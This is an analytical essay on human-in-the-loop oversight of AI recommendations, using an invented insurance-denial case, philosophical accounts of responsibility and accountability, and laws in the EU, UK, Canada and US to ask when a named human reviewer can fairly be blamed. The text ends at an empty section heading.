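# Human-in-the-Loop Oversight as a Way of Assigning Responsibility for AI Recommendations

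## What a human in the loop is and what responsibility means

In human-in-the-loop oversight, an AI system recommends an action, and a person must approve or override the recommendation before it takes effect. Hospitals, courts, public agencies, insurers and other firms use it. The person's job is to catch the system's mistakes and answer for the result. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe this oversight as one of the most popular remedies for worries about AI decisions, and complain that its advocates seldom examine what it consists of.

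In an invented case, a patient recovering from a hip operation asks a health insurer to pay for two more weeks in a rehabilitation clinic. The insurer's AI system predicts that the patient will walk safely in four days and recommends denial. The insurer has named a nurse as the final decision-maker. The nurse signs about sixty files in an eight-hour day and has the right to override any recommendation, which means deciding differently from it. The nurse opens the patient's file and signs the denial. The insurer sends the denial letter, and the patient goes home, falls on the stairs and breaks a wrist.

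Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and all four occur here. "Four days" is a prediction, "deny" is a recommendation, the nurse's signature is the decision, and sending the letter executes it. Nothing in the software separates recommending from deciding. If the insurer let letters go out unsigned, the system would compute the same output from the same file, but that output would be the decision.

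### In, on and over the loop

The nurse is *in* the loop because no claim goes forward without their signature. *Key terms*, an Australian government glossary, uses the same test, requiring that a human review inputs and outputs and make the final decision. If the system instead settled claims by itself while the nurse watched a screen and stepped in when something looked wrong, the nurse would be *on* the loop. The insurer's medical director is *over* the loop, setting the system's rules and a tolerable error rate and reviewing the monthly totals without ever opening a file.

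In practice, if the nurse does nothing, the queue stops when the nurse is in the loop, but every claim goes through when the nurse is on the loop.

Policies use these labels differently, so readers have to check what each one means. PDPC's *Responsible AI made easy for organisations* (2020), a guide from Singapore's data protection regulator, uses "human-over-the-loop" for a supervisor who can take over when the AI meets an unexpected scenario, as a driver does with satellite navigation. The Australian glossary would put that driver on the loop. For the medical director's position, the European Commission's expert group on AI preferred "human in command", in the 2019 definitions that *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes the same role, in which people set the limits and the acceptable risk, audit the results, and can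 suspend the system, but do not intervene case by case.

Even "in the loop" has a weak and a strong reading. The European group defined it as the *capability* for human intervention in every decision cycle, and added that this is often neither possible nor desirable. A nurse who could open any file but opens none would meet the European definition but not the Australian one.

The phrase "human in the loop" is misleading partly because "in the loop" has two meanings. Wilson and colleagues trace the metaphor to engineering work on remotely operated machines, in which sensors send information to a controller and instructions travel back to the machine. A person added to that loop controls the machine. In everyday speech, someone kept "in the loop" receives information but isn't expected to act on it. A nurse who receives every recommendation and never changes one is in the loop in the everyday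 sense, but the phrase sounds as reassuring as it would if the nurse had control.

### Four senses of responsibility

When the patient's family asks who is responsible for the broken wrist, they could mean any of four things. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished the senses of "responsibility" in 1967. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to AI and adds tests for each sense.

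*Causal responsibility* requires only that a person be *a* cause of the outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest a standard legal test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The system recommended denial, the nurse signed the recommendation, and the insurer's rules turned a signed recommendation into a denial. Together these were enough to deny the claim, but no two of them would have been. So the system, the nurse and whoever wrote the rules all count as causes, and the test does not rank them.

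*Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, and it exists before anything goes wrong. The nurse's role is to check the recommendation against the file, and the medical director's is to judge whether the insurer should use the system on such claims at all. Porter and colleagues say an organisation should ask whether it has stated a role clearly, whether the role fits its context, whether the person can achieve it with the support available, and whether it conflicts with the person's other duties. An instruction to read every file in full and also clear sixty a day is hard to achieve, and its two duties conflict.

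Assigning *moral responsibility* takes two steps, attribution and blame. An outcome is attributable to people who caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others can expect. Suppose that, in this case, engineers had warned a claims manager that the system underestimates recovery times for patients who live alone, and the manager told nobody. The manager would deserve more of the blame than the nurse, who had no way of knowing about the problem, even though the manager never saw this patient's file.

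*Legal liability* is exposure to a sanction such as punishment or an order to pay compensation. In common-law countries, the usual claim in a case like this is negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind that falls within the duty. If the nurse was negligent, the insurer may have to pay under vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. This can be consistent with Porter and colleagues' claim that causation is a necessary condition of liability, because someone's breach must still cause the harm, even if the law makes someone else pay for it.

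In this version of events, the nurse had the job of checking, the manager deserves most of the blame, and the insurer might pay for a lapse by either of them. If the family asks who was responsible, the answer depends on which sense of "responsible" they mean.

Porter and colleagues count the AI system only among the causes. They hold that AI systems can have tasks but no duties, liability or blame, because no legal system treats them as persons and because they cannot choose to act otherwise. They assume this in their framework, but report that it is the dominant view among philosophers and lawyers. Ordinary people distinguish less sharply between humans and AI systems. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI advice in bail decisions, found that participants attributed more task, authority, power and obligation to humans than to AI systems, but about equal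 cause, blame, praise and liability to both. They assigned little liability to either, and the researchers guess that participants thought no compensation was due, or that the court or the government owed it. These attitudes do not show who deserves blame, but they suggest that a nurse's signature will not stop patients from blaming the AI system.

Real sign-offs can blur the different senses of responsibility. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires that a reviewer, before releasing an AI output, be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me". An employee who says this has accepted a role, but the wording leaves open whether they have also accepted blame for errors no reader could have spotted, or a share of the legal costs. Oregon also allows sampling for repetitive work such as AI-assisted text scanning, so some outputs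 can be released as "human in the loop" without anyone having looked at them.

### Accountability and the IBM line

Accountability is narrower than responsibility in general. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars would drop consequences from the definition, but Bovens keeps them because the mere possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, and a body other than the forum can impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament acts on it.

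By this definition, the nurse is accountable if an appeals panel can demand reasons for the denial and refer a bad answer to a licensing board. Printing the nurse's name on the letter does not make the nurse accountable if nobody is allowed to question the nurse. Publishing the insurer's denial rates does not either, because that only provides transparency. An accountable nurse can also give a good explanation and deserve no blame.

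A much-quoted early statement of why organisations name a human appears on a page said to come from IBM training material of 1979. It states that "A computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image of the page to a Twitter post of February 2017. The person who posted it said that the page came from internal training, and later that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archivist searched several times and could not find the document. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's own website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but a company site repeating a famous quotation is not independent confirmation. Contributors to *IBM*, a thread on the forum Metabunk, transcribed more text that shows through the paper in the photographs.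 It lists a computer's authority as whatever its social environment grants, its responsibility as performing what the programmer directed, and its accountability as "none whatsoever". The page is probably genuine, but the only evidence for its date is one person's account.

The line's premise fits Bovens's definition well enough, since no forum can make a computer fear consequences. But its conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. A participant in the Metabunk thread rejected that assumption, saying that whoever delegated authority to the computer is accountable. On that view, the insurer could let the system settle claims and hold the medical director to account for the results. The best defence of the line is practical. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that when a whole organisation shares accountability, often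 nobody is accountable, and putting a name on each file guards against that. But it doesn't follow from the line that the person named will have much control over the decision.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) supplied the standard terms for this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over decisions. Different people often hold the two. For example, shareholders have limited control over their board, the board may defer to top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

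Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among projects that look alike at the start, some of them very bad. Either can spend effort to find out which is which. The subordinate then proposes a project, and the superior can always overrule. If the superior has learned about the projects herself, she picks the one she likes best. If she hasn't, she accepts the proposal because a project chosen blindly could be worse, and the subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

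The algebra shows how much homework is worth doing. Let *B* be the value to the superior of her best project, *e* the chance that the subordinate is informed, and *α* the fraction of *B* that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. If she informs herself with probability *E*, at a cost *g(E)* that rises ever more steeply, her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g(E)*.

A little more effort therefore gains her (1 − *αe*)*B* per unit of *E*, and she stops when the extra cost reaches that amount. The gain is 0.70*B* with a mediocre adviser (*e* = 0.5, *α* = 0.6) but about 0.15*B* with a good one (*e* = 0.95, *α* = 0.9), so a sensible superior looks less when the adviser is better.

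Here the nurse is the superior and the AI system is the subordinate. The system has processed the whole record. The nurse has eight minutes, and overriding the system without reading the record would be a guess. Signing is then reasonable, unlike automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice with too little independent checking. It may still be bad for the patient, because *B* measures what the *nurse* has at stake, and a nurse who loses little from a wrong denial has little reason to read the record.

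The analogy is limited because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate favours projects that bring private benefits, such as better career prospects, while a claims system gains nothing from its recommendations. Any gap between those recommendations and what a careful nurse would want comes from how the vendor and the insurer built the system, for instance to reproduce past denials. This difference matters most for workload. In the model, a superior with too many subordinates loses control, but some overload is worthwhile because subordinates show more initiative when they expect not to be overruled. Overloading the nurse saves the insurer wages but has no such effect on the software.

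Aghion and Tirole also distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which an informed superior lets small matters go and intervenes in important ones. A nurse who forbears keeps real authority. But a nurse who forbears and one who rubber-stamps could both have many signatures and few overrides in the insurer's records, so the insurer cannot tell from a low override rate alone which one it employs.

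Naming the nurse gives the nurse a role and formal authority. But people are to blame only if they could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the harm, and those conditions depend on something closer to real authority. A nurse with only formal authority may become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system the nurse barely controlled. Under some laws, it therefore matters whether human involvement was meaningful.

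The insurer therefore has to decide whom to name as responsible and what time, information and power to give that person. It also has to determine whether a system of this kind is suited to predicting how a patient who lives alone will recover, whoever signs the letter. Finally, it has to find out how the nurses use the system, including whether they read the file before the recommendation, open only the denials, or keep a private list of the cases it gets wrong.

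## How organisations and laws name the human who decides

The insurer's nurse became the final decision-maker in several steps. Legislators restricted who may deny a claim. The insurer's managers wrote a policy and a job description, its software team built a screen with two buttons, and the vendor's lawyers drafted a contract under which the system only gives advice. Designation is the naming of a person as final decision-maker over an AI system's recommendations. All of these people took part in it, and they may have had different jobs in mind for the nurse.

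### The instruments of designation

Statutes limit whom an organisation can choose to make the decision, usually by naming a category of person and letting the organisation pick the specific post. Depending on the law, the person who decides must be "a human", a "natural person" with suitable training, or a licensed physician.

An agency or company policy then turns the category into a post, such as "claims reviewer", and a job description lists its duties. A different manager may set the daily quota, which is how duties like the nurse's end up in conflict.

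The sign-off screen designates the decision-maker again for every case. The nurse logs in, reads the recommendation and presses a button, and the software records a name, a time and an outcome. This log reliably shows who clicked and when, but it is poor evidence of what they read first. A badly designed screen can also take away powers that the policy gave. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of an official who may choose among several outcomes but adopts a yes/no process after an algorithm's recommendation. In English law this is fettering discretion, which means giving up in advance a choice the official has a duty to keep open. If the nurse could approve one week of rehabilitation instead of two, a screen with only "accept" and "reject" removes that option.

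Vendors describe their output as advice. Green (2022) collected examples from American courts and agencies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS tool for predicting whether defendants will be arrested again, acknowledged that it can make mistakes and encouraged staff to override it where appropriate. Arnold Ventures, which developed a rival tool, stressed that judges need not follow it. Officials said much the same about the Allegheny screening tool in child welfare, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion when it accepted COMPAS at sentencing in *State v. Loomis*. Green argues that human oversight policies let vendors and agencies shift accountability to front-line staff. The advisory wording helps the vendor because someone else decides whether to follow the advice. It also gives reviewers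 who want to override the system something to show their manager.

Licensing rules bind the person rather than the employer. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that an insurer's medical director had made a medical decision by refusing to approve a gallbladder operation, so the state medical board could review it. For a licensed reviewer, the board is a forum in Bovens's sense that the insurer does not control.

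### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green's survey is a useful baseline for how governments wrote these designations up to about 2021. He gathered 41 documents that required or recommended human oversight of public-sector algorithms, of which 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten were manuals, policies and court cases about American risk-assessment tools. He sorted them by the principle each emphasised.

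| Approach | Documents | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | No significant decision without a person, or extra rights for those affected | The EU's data protection law |
| Insistence on discretion | 14 | A person decides, or is free to depart from the output | Canada's directive for federal agencies |
| "Meaningful" input | 7 | A person's involvement goes beyond a token gesture | Washington State's facial recognition law |

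Limits on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to avoid because, read literally, they stop applying once an organisation adds any person to the process, however brief that person's review. Twelve of these laws also let people request human intervention after an automated decision, but the person already harmed by the decision has to make the request, and may not know they have that right.

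Green's survey is better evidence of the kinds of wording in use than of how common each kind is. He found his documents by searching recent legislation, academic work and news, so they are not a random sample of the world's policies. All ten documents about American risk assessments fall under "discretion", and without them, that group would have only four.

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, used a system that estimated each job seeker's chances of finding work and sorted people into high, medium and low groups, which affected the support they could get. The AMS also stressed discretion, calling the estimate a "second opinion" for its caseworkers, who kept the final say. In medicine, a second opinion implies that two doctors have considered the case separately. But a caseworker who sees the score before meeting the job seeker may never form a separate opinion. Calling the estimate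 a second opinion presents the caseworker as the decision-maker without requiring them to judge the case independently.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data.

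Article 22 does not specify who the human should be or what training they need. The "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to process the data, remains answerable and must be able to demonstrate compliance. The article matters for designation mainly because it covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. If the nurse's review is real, these protections do not apply to the denial.

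The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score but withheld the factors behind it and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court found that calculating the score met all three of Article 22's conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation, which nobody disputed was automated profiling. The score affected OQ significantly because, on the German court's findings, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which the law prohibits unless an exception applies. The Court worried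 that any other reading would leave people without protection, since the agency would not have to explain a score if it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it without knowing how the agency had calculated it.

Suppose an outside vendor sells the insurer its recovery predictions, and the nurses follow nearly all of them. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the vendor may have made the decision, whatever the contract calls its output. But the Court accepted the German court's finding that the banks relied on the score, and it did not say what a bank employee would have to do for the loan decision to count as human. Its reasoning was also based on a situation with three parties. If the insurer builds its own system, one of the Court's reasons no longer applies, because no outsider holds the missing information.

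In December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to the AMS system and sent the case back to a lower court. The outcome depended on how far the computed chances determined the caseworkers' classifications, even if the score was called a second opinion.

### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Huq (2026) notes in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the new safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026.

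Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive categories of data, including health data. For other significant automated decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

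LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in British public services, describes the change as a relaxation that permits full automation of important public-interest tasks. It adds that the duty to clearly explain automated decisions may discourage organisations from using the new freedom.

Under Article 22C, someone refused by an automated decision without human involvement has a right to be told about the decision and to contest it. If an official meaningfully reviews the same recommendation and accepts it, these safeguards no longer apply, even where the AI system materially influenced the result, as Huq points out. This makes sense if meaningful review protects people at least as well as the safeguards it replaces. The rule also gives organisations a reason to call their reviews meaningful.

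Organisations have had little help in deciding whether the label is accurate. According to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a new Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 30 September. Six weeks later, the Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming. The ICO's older guidance, which Green quotes, at least makes clear that a decision does not escape the rules "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it".

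Like the EU rules, the UK rules let the organisation choose the reviewer and keep the organisation accountable. Huq notes that if the reviewer works for a public authority, the authority remains legally responsible for the decision.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act describes the person who oversees a system in more detail than data protection law does. Its duties apply to "high-risk" systems and fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

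Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
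- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a system listed in the Act's Annex III makes or assists in decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people. This duty includes recommendations as well as automated decisions, so it applies to people whom the UK safeguards do not cover.

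The Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve each case. Oversight must be "commensurate" with the risk, and a person *on* the loop may be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, unless the system is used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum and legislation considers the double check disproportionate.

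McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said who the overseer is or exactly how a company should meet the requirement. The complaint about who is fair, because Article 26 of the AI Act lists the qualities an overseer needs without naming a post, and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The complaint about how is overstated, because Article 14 is fairly specific about the overseer's powers, and the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on carrying out the requirement. Workload is a more serious omission. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn the nurse about over-reliance, but the insurer sets the nurse's workload at sixty files a day.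 The nurse's best argument would be that eight minutes a file is not the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of that year. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason stated in the amendment is that technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The amendment also softened a separate duty on training, so that organisations must support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches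 a particular level.

Even in 2028 the insurer might fall outside these rules. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and public authorities' decisions on benefits and healthcare. A private insurer's system for denying claims does not clearly fall into either category. Where the Act does apply, it places duties on the provider and the deployer but none on the overseer. Liability for compensation falls under other law.

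### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal agencies and sets stricter requirements for decisions with greater likely impact. For decisions with "high" or "very high" impact, the 2021 text that Green quotes required specific points of human intervention and a final decision by a human. Later revisions have kept the basic rule. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, a senior official, must ensure that the system's impact is assessed before it goes live and that employees are trained to review, explain and oversee it. The directive therefore makes a human responsible for each high-impact decision and a senior official responsible for the system, while the department remains answerable for the decision.

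The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, train the people who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum lets each agency choose the overseer. State governments are adding their own rules. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states that combine human review with inventories or impact assessments. Spatola worries that policymakers will mistake a human's presence for human judgement.

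Health insurance has the most specific American rules, and they would change the nurse's position considerably. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A nurse might qualify, depending on the claim. The nurse would not qualify in Arizona, where since mid-2026 a medical director has had to personally review each medical-necessity denial and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". It is arguable whether a system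 has partly made the decision when staff nearly always follow its recommendations.

Federal rules require Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover many older Americans, to have a physician or other suitable health professional review a medical-necessity denial before issuing it. The agency that runs Medicare said in 2024 that plans may use algorithms to assist, but must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. For example, a predicted stay of four days, based on similar patients, would not be enough to end someone's rehabilitation.

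In all these schemes, the insurer remains responsible for its denials. A licensing board can also discipline the named clinician, whether or not anyone sues the insurer.

### What makes involvement meaningful

Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" input in any of the seven documents that required it, but he identified three shared components. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh its output alongside everything else relevant to the case rather than depend on it. A workable definition based on these components is that human involvement is meaningful when someone who can change the outcome, and who understands the system well enough to question it, considers the relevant information about the case before the decision takes effect.

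Under this definition, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation from a very accurate system can still be meaningfully involved, because the definition concerns the review and not how often the reviewer disagrees. This involvement is hard to prove. Suppose the nurse handles 1,200 files a month and the system is wrong once in 200 files, which makes six errors a month on average. If the nurse has a one-half chance of catching each error, the chance of a month with no overrides is about 5%, so such a month should worry the insurer. If the system is instead wrong once in 10,000 files, even a nurse who catches every error will have no overrides in almost nine months out of ten, so the override rate is least useful for checking the nurse's review when the system is most accurate.

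*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on earlier research to describe an "accuracy-trust paradox": people come to trust accurate systems and are then less likely to notice when one fails. A nurse who began by reading every file might stop after finding no errors for a year. The nurse would have the same authority and training, but their involvement would no longer be meaningful. An insurer that wants to rely on such a review needs evidence of what the nurse opened and considered, including when they agreed with the system.

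A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary cannot weigh a fact that the system left out, even with full authority and plenty of time. The British Home Office has tested this arrangement in asylum cases, with one tool that summarises interviews and another that searches country information. In its own evaluation of the pilot, published in 2025, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines both tools under human rights law, public law, data protection and the equality duty.

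A summary can be harder to check than a score, even though it makes no recommendation and so can look less risky. A score is visibly a judgement, and a caseworker can compare it with the file. If the summary has replaced the file, the caseworker has nothing to compare it with. On the definition above, a decision made from the summary alone is not meaningfully reviewed when the missing material could have affected it. The decision is meaningfully reviewed if the caseworker checks the transcript for the points that decide the claim. It is less clear whether the SCHUFA reasoning applies to summaries, because that case concerned a probability value that largely determined the outcome.

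The best-known example of fast review comes from Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on the company's PxDx system, which checked the tests and procedures on a bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered them justified. When they did not match, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal records ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

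Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it covered low-cost procedures, and that the review took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. These points affect how much harm the process did, since a patient with an unexpected bill is better off than one whom the insurer sends home early. But they do not justify the doctors' signatures. Nobody can consider a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds, and the doctors had little reason to try if they could not see the records. Cigna's best defence would be that the matching rule was right and needed no doctor. That may be true of some routine tests, but even then the doctors were signing for reviews that had not happened.

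Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including an argument based on the wording of Cigna's health plans. The plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the patients alleged that an algorithm had decided instead. Naming the decision-maker worked against Cigna because patients can try to enforce a promise that a particular kind of person will decide.

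### The duty to inquire in English law

All these rules concern how the reviewer treats the case. Huq argues that English public law already requires an authority that relies on AI advice to also inquire into the AI system.

The argument starts from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, which the House of Lords decided in 1976. A newly elected council had dropped a plan to turn its grammar schools into comprehensives. That left it little time to select pupils for the coming year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State judged the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not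 informed himself adequately, because he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq applies the second of these questions to officials who receive AI recommendations. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the decision rests partly on the facts of the case and partly on an assumption that the system is suitable for this kind of decision and reliable enough to follow. Whether that assumption is right depends on the system's training data, design and testing. An official who relies heavily on the system when nobody has checked these things resembles the minister who never asked whether the council could manage without the teachers. How much inquiry is reasonable would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system.

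Several sources support looking beyond the single case. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats *Tameside* as one route for challenging public bodies that failed to collect systemic information. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the provenance, relevance or quality of its key inputs. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, includes the scalability of errors among the problems that algorithms raise for administrative law. An official's mistaken assumption about a scoring system affects everyone the system scores, so it reaches further than a mistaken assumption about one council.

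The obstacle is the lenient standard of review. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, even if further inquiry would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is adequate when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where important rights are at stake. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes, until deciding without it is irrational. He can also cite *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal confirmed that having the relevant information is more important when an authority has wide discretion.

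Huq's reading requires less of the courts and seems the likelier of the two to succeed, but it would probably catch only the worst cases. An authority that had read the vendor's accuracy figures and run a short pilot could say that it had inquired, even if the pilot was poor. The duty also binds public authorities, so it does not normally cover a private insurer. Caseworkers could not sensibly be expected to each investigate the software between appointments, so someone more senior would have to do it once, repeat it when the system or its use changed, and tell the caseworkers what they had found.

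Few litigants have tested these rules. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) reports very few legal challenges to automated decision-making in the UK over ten years, although automation is widespread in government. Claims about AI-assisted decisions may be rarer still, because the right to information under Article 22C covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A person whose refusal letter carries an official's signature may therefore never learn that a system was involved.

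## When a named person can fairly be held responsible

The case for naming a final decision-maker rests on a short argument:

1. Someone must answer for each decision.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. The reviewer has the last word on each decision.
4. So the reviewer should answer for it.

The first two premises are roughly right but support less than they seem to. The third is often false in the sense that matters for blame.

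"Someone must answer" is true if it means that a patient whose claim an insurer denies deserves reasons from somebody, but not if it means that every bad outcome has a culprit. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) imagines a NASA technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss, as it does for many accidents through taxes and insurance. Even when someone must answer, it doesn't have to be a different person for each decision, since one medical director could answer for all of an insurer's denials.

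Few philosophers or lawyers dispute the second premise, but it rules out only the machine. The vendor, the engineers, the medical director and the insurer's board could still be responsible, and only the third premise singles out the nurse.

### What a reviewer needs in order to deserve blame

The nurse has the last word on paper, but fair blame requires more than that. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person needs four things to oversee a system effectively:

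- *Causal power*: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know how to reduce it.
- *Self-control*: they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

On their account, the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) are enough for moral responsibility. Good oversight also requires fitting intentions, but a person can be blamed without them. A racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately marks down applicants of colour meets all three conditions, and is more blameworthy because of the bad intention. The three conditions serve about the same purpose as Porter and colleagues' test for attributing an outcome to someone, so a reviewer who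 meets them deserves blame only if they also failed in a duty.

An override button does not guarantee causal power. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for an option that makes no real difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The nurse's right to override would be a pseudo-option if a supervisor reinstated the denial every time. An unattractive option is still real, so a nurse who must write a two-page report after each override does have that power. But Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must report their overrides may stop making them when they cannot think of a good explanation. It seems fair to let such burdens reduce the nurse's blame without removing it.

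Epistemic access is harder to judge, because the nurse may know some relevant facts and not others. A nurse who never opened the patient's file could still have learned from it that the patient lives alone and has stairs at home, but had no way of finding out about the system's error for patients who live alone. Sterz and colleagues define responsibility as responsibility *for* some particular aspect of the world, so the nurse can be responsible for leaving the file unopened without being responsible for the flaw in the software.

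People can also lack self-control when nobody is forcing them to do anything. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. By the fifty-eighth file of the day, the nurse may be unable to read closely, however much they want to.

An insurer could reply that the nurse knew all along that eight minutes was too short and signed anyway.

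### Tracing responsibility back to earlier choices

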